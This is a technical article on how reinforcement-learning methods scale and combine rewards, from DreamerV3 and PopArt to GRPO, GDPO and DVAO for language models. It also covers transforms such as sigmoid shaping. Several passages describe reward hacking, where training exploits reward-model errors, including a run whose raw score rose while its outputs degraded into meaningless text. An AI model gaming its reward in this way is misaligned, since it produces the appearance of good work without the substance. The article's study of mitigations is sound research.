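Compression causes a different error when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a state leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. The average of the two symlog values is 3.45, which converts back to about 31, although the true average is 500. DreamerV3 therefore divides the possible rewards and returns into bins that grow exponentially wider, and the network estimates the probability of each bin. The prediction is the average of the bins' values weighted by these probabilities, which would be 500 in this example. Training adjusts only the probabilities, so the size of the updates doesn't depend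 on the size of the rewards.

### Leaving small returns alone

The part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions, the actor, needs its own scale. It receives a small bonus for varying its actions, which encourages exploration. If returns run into the thousands, a bonus of fixed size has no effect, and if they are tiny, the bonus dominates. Hafner and colleagues therefore divide the advantage by a measure of the range of returns, S:

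$$\frac{R - v}{\max(1,\,S)}$$

R is the return and v is the critic's prediction. S is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smoothed over time. Using percentiles prevents a few extreme returns from setting the scale. If 99% of returns lie between 0 and 10 and the other 1% are 10,000, the full range is about 10,000, but the percentile range is at most 10.

When S is below 1, the formula divides by 1 instead, so it shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones. This matters when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent has not yet found any reward, and its estimated returns differ by only 0.01 because of errors in the critic. Dividing by 0.01 would make these errors as large as real differences between good and bad actions. The actor would then learn from the errors, which could outweigh the exploration bonus when the agent most needs to explore. Standardization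 can also magnify such errors, because the standard deviation is close to zero when nearly all returns are the same.

The drawback is that the effect of the threshold of 1 depends on the reward's units. If a game pays 0.001 for each success, the formula treats real differences between actions as if they might be noise. Hafner and colleagues accept this to keep some information about the absolute size of returns, which full normalization discards.

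DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks using the same settings. In an earlier version of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) removed DreamerV3's techniques one at a time on 14 tasks. Scaling the returns and using exponentially spaced bins were among the most important, although each technique made a large difference on some tasks and little on others.

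### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on one method. The options are hard to compare, partly because, as *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) notes, there are no standard results for agents that learn the full set of Atari games together by playing them.

Clipping remains common for agents that learn one Atari game at a time. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for example, reduces rewards to −1, 0 or 1 for training but reports the real scores. *K-Score* (2026) says that methods that train a policy directly commonly standardize returns or advantages with a running mean and standard deviation, but that this can cause problems when the rewards change as the agent learns.

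PopArt is still in use, though it can need safeguards. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) applied it to a set of games with separate statistics for each level. The researchers set a minimum for the standard deviation and switched normalization off for the first 50 updates, because without this delay the first update produced enormous gradients. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on a simple game called Catch and found that it protected against large rewards but not small ones. When the rewards were 1,000 times their normal size, an agent with PopArt scored 0.996 and one without it scored 0.002. When they were a thousandth of normal, both agents scored below 0.01.

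*ARROW* (2026) lists PopArt and DreamerV3's symlog as standard remedies but instead scales each game's rewards by a constant, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. The researchers based these constants on agents trained on each game alone. This method is simple and keeps the exchange rates between games fixed, but it requires knowing the games in advance.

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), predicts rewards and returns with exponentially spaced bins, like its predecessor DreamerV3. But it trains its policy only on the sign of each advantage, which shows whether a return was better or worse than expected. This removes the need to scale returns and gives every task equal weight. It is less drastic than clipping the rewards, because the size of each reward still affects whether a return is better than expected. But it can favor actions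 that usually do well over actions that do better on average. Suppose one action gains 1 point 60% of the time and loses 10 points otherwise, while another loses 1 point 60% of the time and gains 10 otherwise. If the agent tries both equally often, its expected return is 0. The first action beats that expectation more often, so training on signs alone favors it, even though it loses 3.4 points on average and the other gains 3.4.

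Some engineers avoid the problem by giving every task rewards of the same size. In *AlphaNIST* (2026), a robot learns to thread parts, mesh gears and insert pegs, and each task gives a reward of 1 if the assembly error is below a common threshold and 0 otherwise. One policy and one value function can then learn all three tasks without separate scales. This works because the three tasks, unlike Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, are similar enough to share a definition of success.

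## Language models trained on several rewards at once

PopArt can give every Atari game its own reward scale because the agent never has to trade points in one game for points in another. Language models do face such trade-offs, for example between a correct response that is too long and a short one that is wrong, so rescaling their rewards can change which response training favors.

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

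Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the program samples a group of responses from the model, for example 16, and scores them. It then standardizes the scores within the group, which serves as the comparison set. Each response's standardized score is its advantage, A. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages have larger effects. The group's mean replaces the critic that the Atari agents used to predict returns, so the developer doesn't have to train a second network. The program discards the advantages after one round of training, whereas people store the relative values of symbols.

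Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 8 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra influence to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

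### Different scores, same advantages

Developers with several rewards usually added them and applied GRPO to the total. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA pointed out that this can produce the same advantages for quite different results. Their simplest example has two responses and two pass/fail rewards, so each response totals 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response earns both rewards instead of one.

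These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The other calculations in this section use the population version, which gives −1 and 1 in both cases. With two responses, dividing by either version removes the size of the difference between their rewards and keeps only its sign, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes.

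Adding the rewards first also hides which ones a response earned. A correct but badly formatted response and a wrong but well-formatted one both total 1, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that any two responses in a group with the same weighted total get the same advantage, whichever rewards they earned.

Whether this second loss is a fault depends on what the weights mean. If a developer values a point of format as much as a point of correctness, the two responses are equally good and should get the same advantage. The loss in the first example is harder to defend, because a total of 2 is better than a total of 1 by the developer's standard.

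Liu and colleagues' remedy is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). It standardizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies the results by the developer's weights and adds them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{jk} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}$$

Here r_jk is the score of response j on reward k. Total scores of 0 and 1 still give sums of −0.707 and 0.707, but total scores of 0 and 2 give −1.414 and 1.414. GDPO then standardizes these sums across the whole batch of prompts. Each group's sums already average zero, so this step divides every advantage by the same number and leaves their order and signs unchanged.

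GDPO preserves more distinctions than GRPO, but not all of them. Liu and colleagues also describe three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so each response totals 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and the researchers state that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. Each reward's standardized scores are nonzero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

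### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of task. In the first, they trained models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters to call outside software, rewarding both format and correctness. The table shows the smaller model's results on a standard test of tool use, averaged over five training runs.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Correct format |
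|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the larger model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 39.2% to 40.9% and correct formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so totals of 0 and 1 get advantages of ±0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 get ±1. But the model trained this way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The ranges of the two scores may also have contributed. When the responses in a group differ only in format, their totals differ by at most one point, whereas differences in correctness can reach six. GRPO's division enlarges these format differences, and without it they have little influence on the model.

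For the mathematics task, three models were trained on 40,000 competition-level problems. Each response could earn one point for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows the models' results on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. In each cell, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of responses over the length limit.

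| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

Both methods made the models' answers much shorter and less accurate on these problems, but GDPO reduced accuracy less. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. Five of those 10 were with the smallest model. With that model, GRPO's correctness score began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

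For the code task, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 programming problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO raised the average share of tests passed on four benchmarks from 60.9% to 63.4%. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

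### How the group sets the exchange rate

Standardizing each reward separately also changes how much each reward counts relative to the others. In GDPO's formula, the effective weight of each raw point of reward k is w_k/sd(r_k), the developer's weight divided by the reward's standard deviation in the group.

This ratio describes the gap between two responses in the same group. Changing one response's score would also shift the group's mean and standard deviation. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive the exact sensitivity of a response's advantage to its own score, where G is the size of the group and A_k is the response's standardized score on reward k:

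$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial r_k} = \frac{w_k}{\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}\left(1 - \frac{1}{G} - \frac{A_k^2}{G}\right)$$

For example, a group of 16 responses might include 8 that are correct and 15 that are well formatted, with the developer's weights for both rewards set to 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.242 for format. A point of correctness then counts for 1/0.5 = 2 and a point of format for 1/0.242 = 4.13, about 2.07 times as much. This ratio and the tables below are calculations from the formulas, not experimental results.

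Suppose the one badly formatted response is also correct. The table shows the advantages under each method, before GDPO's final rescaling across the batch.

| Response | Number in group | Rewards added first | Rewards standardized separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |

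When the program adds the rewards before standardizing them, it discourages the correct but badly formatted answer as much as each wrong one. When it standardizes them separately, it discourages that answer almost four times as much as a wrong one. A developer might want this if the format is essential, but the ratio depends on how many responses happened to pass each test.

The ratio also changes as the model improves. In the next table, 8 of the 16 answers are always correct, and the number that are well formatted varies.

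| Well-formatted responses out of 16 | Value of a format point relative to a correctness point |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.15 |
| 14 | 1.51 |
| 15 | 2.07 |
| 16 | no effect |

Each remaining mistake therefore counts for more as mistakes become rarer, until a group contains none. The size of a lone mistake makes no difference. If 15 responses score 1 for format and the last one scores 0.99, its standardized score is −3.87, the same as if it had scored 0. Jiang and colleagues' formula gives the same result, because the expression in parentheses is zero for a group of 16 and a standardized score of −3.87. DreamerV3 avoids this problem by never enlarging small differences, but GDPO has no such limit.

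An irrelevant response can also change the ranking, as the decoy apartment did. Suppose three responses score (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0) on two rewards with equal weights. If the program adds the rewards before standardizing, the first two responses each total 3 and get an advantage of 0.71. If it standardizes the rewards separately, the first response gets 0.71, the second −0.19 and the third −0.52. Training would then make the second response less likely, although its total is tied for the highest. Without the third response, separate standardization would give the other two an advantage of zero. These figures are also calculations, and nobody has reported this group from a real training run.

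Decision analysts call such changes rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces research on rank reversal to Belton and Gear, who found that under a common scoring method, adding an option worse than or nearly identical to an existing one could change the ranking of the existing options. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) warns that people could exploit this by changing how an irrelevant option is evaluated.

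A single reversal probably matters less in training than in a one-time choice, because the model produces many groups of responses, and a third response may favor one kind of answer in one group and another kind in the next. But the errors will not cancel if the model's responses consistently vary more on one reward than on another. The model's own behavior then determines how much each reward counts relative to the others, and this changes as the model learns.

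### When changing the weights doesn't work

Liu and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weights could restore the intended priorities in the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of responses to AIME problems that were too long by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers explain that brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns it first almost regardless of the weights.

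Lowering the weight on length can have little effect, partly because of how GRPO and GDPO standardize rewards. On a hard question, all 16 answers may be wrong, so only the length score varies. GRPO's standardization then removes the weight, and a short wrong answer gets the same advantage whether the weight on length is 1 or 0.25. GDPO's first standardization leaves the weight in place, but its second, across the batch, can undo much of the reduction. This happens when few groups in the batch contain both correct and wrong answers, because the length scores then largely determine the batch's standard deviation.

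In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with models that generate several tokens at once. They rewarded both accuracy and speed (the number of tokens generated per step), and standardized the two rewards separately. When every response in a group was wrong, only speed was left to reward. Their program therefore uses a prompt only if at least one response is correct and the responses differ enough in speed.

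Liu and colleagues instead changed the reward itself. A response earns the easy reward only if its score on the hard one reaches a threshold, t:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the mathematics task, a short answer then earned a point for length only if it was correct. When all the answers to a question were wrong, they all scored zero for length, and the model no longer learned to shorten its answers at the expense of accuracy. The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME results.

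| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO made the model more accurate and much briefer than before training. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects, with each reduction in the weight on length now leading to more overlong responses. One drawback is that the model learns nothing about accuracy or length from a question it never answers correctly.

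*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training models on one or a few processors, also recommends granting side rewards only for correct answers. Verma tried four versions of GDPO and describes the method as a failure. These were small-scale runs by one engineer, so they are better evidence of how easily the method can go wrong than of how well it works on average.

### Mixed results for GDPO

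Later experiments have confirmed some of GDPO's advantages. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, repeated the tool-calling task with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and a newer version of the test. Accuracy was 50.4% with GDPO and 48.5% with GRPO, while the rate of correct formatting was 97.1% with GDPO and 81.0% with GRPO. The gains may be smaller on other tasks. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, trained two models to follow instructions with 5 to 13 constraints and gave each constraint its own reward. GDPO's average scores were only 0.1 and 0.3 points above GRPO's, which is less than the variation between runs. On writing database queries, the gains were 2.0 and 0.6 points.

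Jiang and colleagues got much worse results. They trained two base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on mathematics with rewards for correctness and length. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 33.3% |
| Rewards added first | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| Rewards standardized separately | 38.8% | 45.4% |
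| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% |

GDPO made both models less accurate than before training, although nearly all their responses met the length limit. As Jiang and colleagues describe the methods, GDPO differs from separate standardization alone, the row above it, only in the final rescaling across the batch. Separate standardization alone did almost as well as adding the rewards first, so it probably didn't cause the drop in accuracy. The rescaling may have, perhaps by enlarging the few remaining differences once most groups had no variation. But some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed without this step, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the training settings.

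### A correction that restores the exchange rates

Jiang and colleagues' own method, dynamic variance-adaptive advantage optimization (DVAO), also standardizes each reward separately, but then gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group:

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,\operatorname{sd}(r_k)}{\sum_l w_l\,\operatorname{sd}(r_l)}$$

The researchers describe this as emphasizing the rewards with the strongest learning signal. Substituting these weights into the sum of standardized rewards shows that they also have a simpler effect. Each standard deviation in the numerator cancels the one that the standardization divided by, which leaves

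$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\sum_l w_l\,\operatorname{sd}(r_l)}$$

where R is the ordinary weighted total. DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group exactly as their raw totals do, and one point of format keeps the value that the developer gave it. Multiplying by the standard deviation acts as a downstream correction, like the one Rustichini and colleagues proposed for monkeys choosing between juices. DVAO differs from GRPO only in the divisor, which is larger unless the rewards rise and fall together, so the advantages are usually smaller.

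DVAO also fails to separate the cases in Liu and colleagues' first example. With equal weights, it gives totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, because a second varying reward doubles both the gap between the totals and the divisor. But DVAO was more accurate than GDPO on mathematics and tool use in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that failing to separate such cases matters less than Liu and colleagues' analysis implies, and that the size and stability of the updates may matter more.

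An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), went in the opposite direction. It showed that when rewards are added together first, GRPO is biased toward whichever reward has the highest variance, and it proposed rescaling the rewards by their variance. It reports improvements in machine translation and instruction following. Equalizing the variances makes sense when they differ because of arbitrary units, such as one score out of 1 and another out of 100, but less sense when a reward varies little because the model has already mastered it.

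### Weights that follow the model's progress

Several methods standardize each reward separately, as GDPO does, but give less weight to rewards the model has nearly mastered. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average score as a fraction of the possible range, and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. *SAW* (2026) adjusts the weights according to each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, which is small when nearly every response succeeds.

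In the group with 8 correct and 15 well-formatted responses, if the whole batch has the same success rates, the first method with γ = 0.75 reduces the value of a format point from 2.07 correctness points to 0.43. This corrects the emphasis on rare formatting mistakes, but the exchange rate between the two rewards still varies.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* compares these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to give correct and brief answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and average response length.

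| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| Weights reduced by (1 − s)^0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

The two methods that account for progress were the most accurate, but their responses were also about 75% longer than GDPO's, so some of the improvement may come from giving up less accuracy for brevity. GRPO's responses were almost as long but much less accurate, so length doesn't explain all of it. DVAO did worse than GDPO here, whereas Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. In both comparisons, the researchers' proposed method came first.

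Weighting by progress gives a reward a large weight while its score is low, on the assumption that the score can improve. But a score may stay low because the scoring program is faulty or the task is beyond the model, and the reward would then keep its large weight indefinitely. The method also does not protect skills the model has already learned. On three of four programming benchmarks, it led to slightly more programs with errors than GDPO did.

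Zheng and colleagues examine the same issue across a whole batch. A reward affects a group only if the responses differ on it. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p and groups of G responses, this happens with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. If 99% of responses are well formatted, only about 4% of groups of four contain a formatting mistake, but about 27% of groups of 32 do. GDPO gives each reward the same total squared advantage in every group where it varies. A rare formatting mistake therefore counts heavily within its own group, but the format reward has little influence on the whole batch when few groups contain a mistake.

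Zheng and colleagues compensate by giving larger weights, up to a limit, to rewards that vary in fewer groups. In the tool-calling task, their method brought the format score to 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Final accuracy improved by less than one percentage point over GDPO. The method also gives more weight to a reward that almost every response earns, because such a reward varies in few groups, whereas reducing the weight of mastered rewards would give it less. The two approaches agree only on rewards that the model rarely earns, which both weight relatively heavily.

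### Problems that reweighting leaves alone

All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If a tool call is correct but lacks a required tag, training also discourages the correct parts. Zhai and colleagues address this by running the model over its response twice, with and without the information that one reward depends on, such as the required format. They then assign more of that reward's advantage to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most. After 10 training steps on tool calls, 97% of responses had the correct format, compared with 2% for GDPO. The final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but on database queries the method improved the average by 1.3 and 1.6 points. Shuffling the token weights within each response eliminated the improvement, so it depended on matching each reward to the right tokens. The extra computation made each training step 10% to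 20% longer.

Another problem is that adding rewards lets success on one make up for failure on another, even if the program standardizes them first. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained a model to modify potential drug molecules, improving some properties while keeping others within limits. Before this training, it succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training it on the average of the properties' scores reduced the success rate to 24.2% with GRPO and 9.5% with GDPO. Replacing the average with formulas that give the most weight to a molecule's worst properties raised the rates to 39.7% and 37.3%.

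## Rewards with ceilings and diminishing returns

Rescaling changes how much each point of a reward adds to the total, but a high enough score on one reward can still make up for failure on another. Engineers can limit this by transforming each reward before adding it, so that later points add less than earlier ones. Suppose one response scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 4 for each. The table shows their totals under different transforms.

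| Transform | (10, 0) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Square root | 3.16 | 4 |
| ln(1 + x) | 2.40 | 3.22 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 5 | 8 |

The plain sum ranks the lopsided response first, and the three transforms reverse the order. Because these transforms are fixed, adding a third response can't change the ranking of the other two.

Flattening a reward so that very high scores add little also reduces the gain from exploiting its errors. Many of the scores in language-model training come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they will prefer. Training can find responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, which is called reward hacking.

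### Good on every count

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transform from the way reward models learn. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

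Only differences matter here. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions the same, so the scores have no natural zero, and a curved transform needs one. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference score for each prompt and call a response good if a person would prefer it to a response with that score. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good:

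$$u = \ln \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The table shows this log-sigmoid transform next to the plain sigmoid, which later researchers used.

| Score relative to the reference | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so each point of improvement counts almost fully. Above the reference it levels off toward 0.

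The logarithm comes from the training objective. Developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(u/γ), where u is the response's reward and γ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If γ is 1 and u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good, the multiplier is that probability. The trained model behaves as if someone had sampled from the starting model and kept only good responses.

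The same reasoning explains why we can add the transformed rewards. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the probability that it is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Wang and colleagues give the example of one response with a 90% chance of being good on each property and another with chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw score. With the transform and γ = 1, training favors the first by a factor of about 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45.

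The independence assumption is necessary because separate reward models contain no information about how their judgments are correlated. If a response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, the chance that it is good on both could be from 80% to 90%. At 50% each, the chance could be from 0% to 50%, so the approximation is least reliable for mediocre responses.

Wang and colleagues trained small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on conversations that people had compared. They then used these models to train a version of Google's PaLM 2, repeating the training with different penalties. They scored the results with a larger reward model not used in the training. When they combined the two rewards, they counted a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. Training on the sum of the transformed rewards produced wins more often than training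 on the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores.

The transform also won when the researchers did no further training and only picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses from the starting model. Picking from the starting model's own responses leaves little room for reward hacking, so the improvement probably came from how the transform combines the rewards. In separate training runs on each reward, the transform reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which reward models tend to overrate.

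### A sigmoid for a single reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the sigmoid without the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference is the score of a response from the starting model, or an average over several such comparisons. The policy begins as a copy of that model, so most differences start close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Learning is therefore fast early on and slows as scores rise.

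They tested this on Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that trains a critic to predict returns. The table shows selected results after one pass through the data. Another language model judged how often each trained model's responses beat the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

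| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Range-normalized | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The raw score kept rising while the quality of the responses collapsed. One response to a request for slides about aerospace electronics was a meaningless string of technical and celestial phrases. Standardization and clipping did not help, perhaps because both used running statistics. The clipping ceiling was one standard deviation above the running mean, so it could rise with the inflated scores. Range normalization worked for the first pass, but its win rate fell during the second, while the sigmoid's stayed high.

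The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It has no lower limit, so very bad responses still produce large negative rewards, which may destabilize the critic. A bounded reward is also smaller relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Fu and colleagues found that raising this penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate too, so some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from making rewards smaller rather than from the shape of its curve.

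Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's predicted chance of a response beating the reference matched the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. The sigmoid reaches 0.8 when a response scores 1.4 points above the reference, and higher scores can add at most another 0.2.

The benefit depended on the model and the training method. With PPO, raw rewards led to collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B but not on Qwen3-4B, where the sigmoid made little difference. With GRPO, which has no critic, the win rate on Llama3.1-8B fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Fu and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the critic. GRPO may also undo the flattening when it standardizes rewards. If two responses score 4 and 6 points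 above the reference, the sigmoid turns these into 0.982 and 0.998, but standardizing within the pair gives −1 and 1, just as it would for the raw scores.

The sigmoid did little to improve the best model found during training. Its main advantage was that quality stayed high for longer, so developers had more time to stop training before quality declined.

The sigmoid is also a poor choice for combining rewards, because it flattens at the bottom as well as the top. Suppose one response is 4 points above the reference on helpfulness and 4 below on safety, while another is 1 point below on both. Adding the sigmoids gives 1.00 for the first response and 0.54 for the second, so the lopsided response ranks higher. With log-sigmoids, the totals are −4.04 and −2.63, and the balanced response ranks higher. To prevent a high score on one reward from offsetting a very low score on another, the transform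 therefore needs both a ceiling and a penalty that keeps growing as scores fall.

### Losses that count more than gains

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed a transform that penalizes failure much more heavily. Their exponential-log transform is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

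A gain of 3 becomes 1.39, while a loss of 3 becomes −19.1. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 3 takes about 194 million. Gains have diminishing returns but no ceiling, so in principle the agent always has an incentive to improve.

The researchers tested it in four small grid worlds, each with a performance objective and a safety objective. In BreakableBottles, for example, an agent delivers bottles along a corridor and may drop and break one. They compared the transform with a plain sum and with an existing method that first brings safety up to a threshold and then maximizes performance. The table shows average scores during 5,000 episodes of learning, over 100 repetitions. One unit of safety counts as 10 to 50 units of performance in the score, depending on the task.

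| Task | Threshold method | Plain sum | Exponential-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.81 | 1.48 | 6.54 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.09 | 28.76 | 27.99 |
| Doors | 3.87 | −0.47 | 4.38 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 | −14.97 | −10.29 |

The transform made a large difference in BreakableBottles, but it did far worse than the threshold method in Sokoban, where the agent must not push a box into a corner. After learning, the threshold method and the best of the new transforms performed similarly, so the gains were mostly from fewer mistakes during learning.

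The results also depended on how the rewards were scaled. In BreakableBottles, the transform scored between 5.5 and 6.5 whether the researchers multiplied the performance rewards by 0.01 or by 100. Multiplying the safety rewards by 100 reduced its score to −3.49, while the plain sum scored 6.05. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for values between about −3 and 3. It would turn a loss of 100 into a negative number with 44 digits, which would outweigh every other reward. But in Sokoban, making the safety rewards ten times as large raised the transform's score from −10.29 to 10.92.

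In these experiments, the researchers transformed the agent's predictions of total reward. When they instead transformed each reward as it arrived, the advantage in BreakableBottles disappeared. If the transformation is ln(1 + x), ten rewards of 1 add up to 6.9 when transformed separately, but their total of 10 becomes only 2.4. An agent whose rewards are transformed separately could therefore avoid diminishing returns by collecting a large reward in small pieces. This matters less for a language model that gets a single score for each complete response.

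### Set points and diminishing returns

Roland Pihlakas, one of the inventors of that transform, argues that designers should treat two kinds of goals differently. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta describe biological needs as having a target range, so that too much harms the need itself, as eating without limit harms nutrition. Resources used for other ends, such as money, have no such limit, but each additional unit is worth less. A reward with a set point therefore suits biological needs, and a concave reward suits these resources.

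Goals with set points are scored by their squared distance from the target, as in homeostatic models of animals, so the agent should attend to whichever goal is furthest from its target. Pihlakas expects this to make AI systems less prone to extreme behavior, because no single goal can yield unlimited reward.

Smith and colleagues tested a related rule that squares safety violations and leaves the performance reward as it is. In BreakableBottles it scored 1.43, about the same as the plain sum. Multiplying the safety rewards by 10 raised its score to 6.32, probably because squaring shrinks any violation smaller than 1, so the rule penalized such violations only lightly in the original units. The plain sum also improved, to 5.61, so much of the gain came from weighting safety more heavily.

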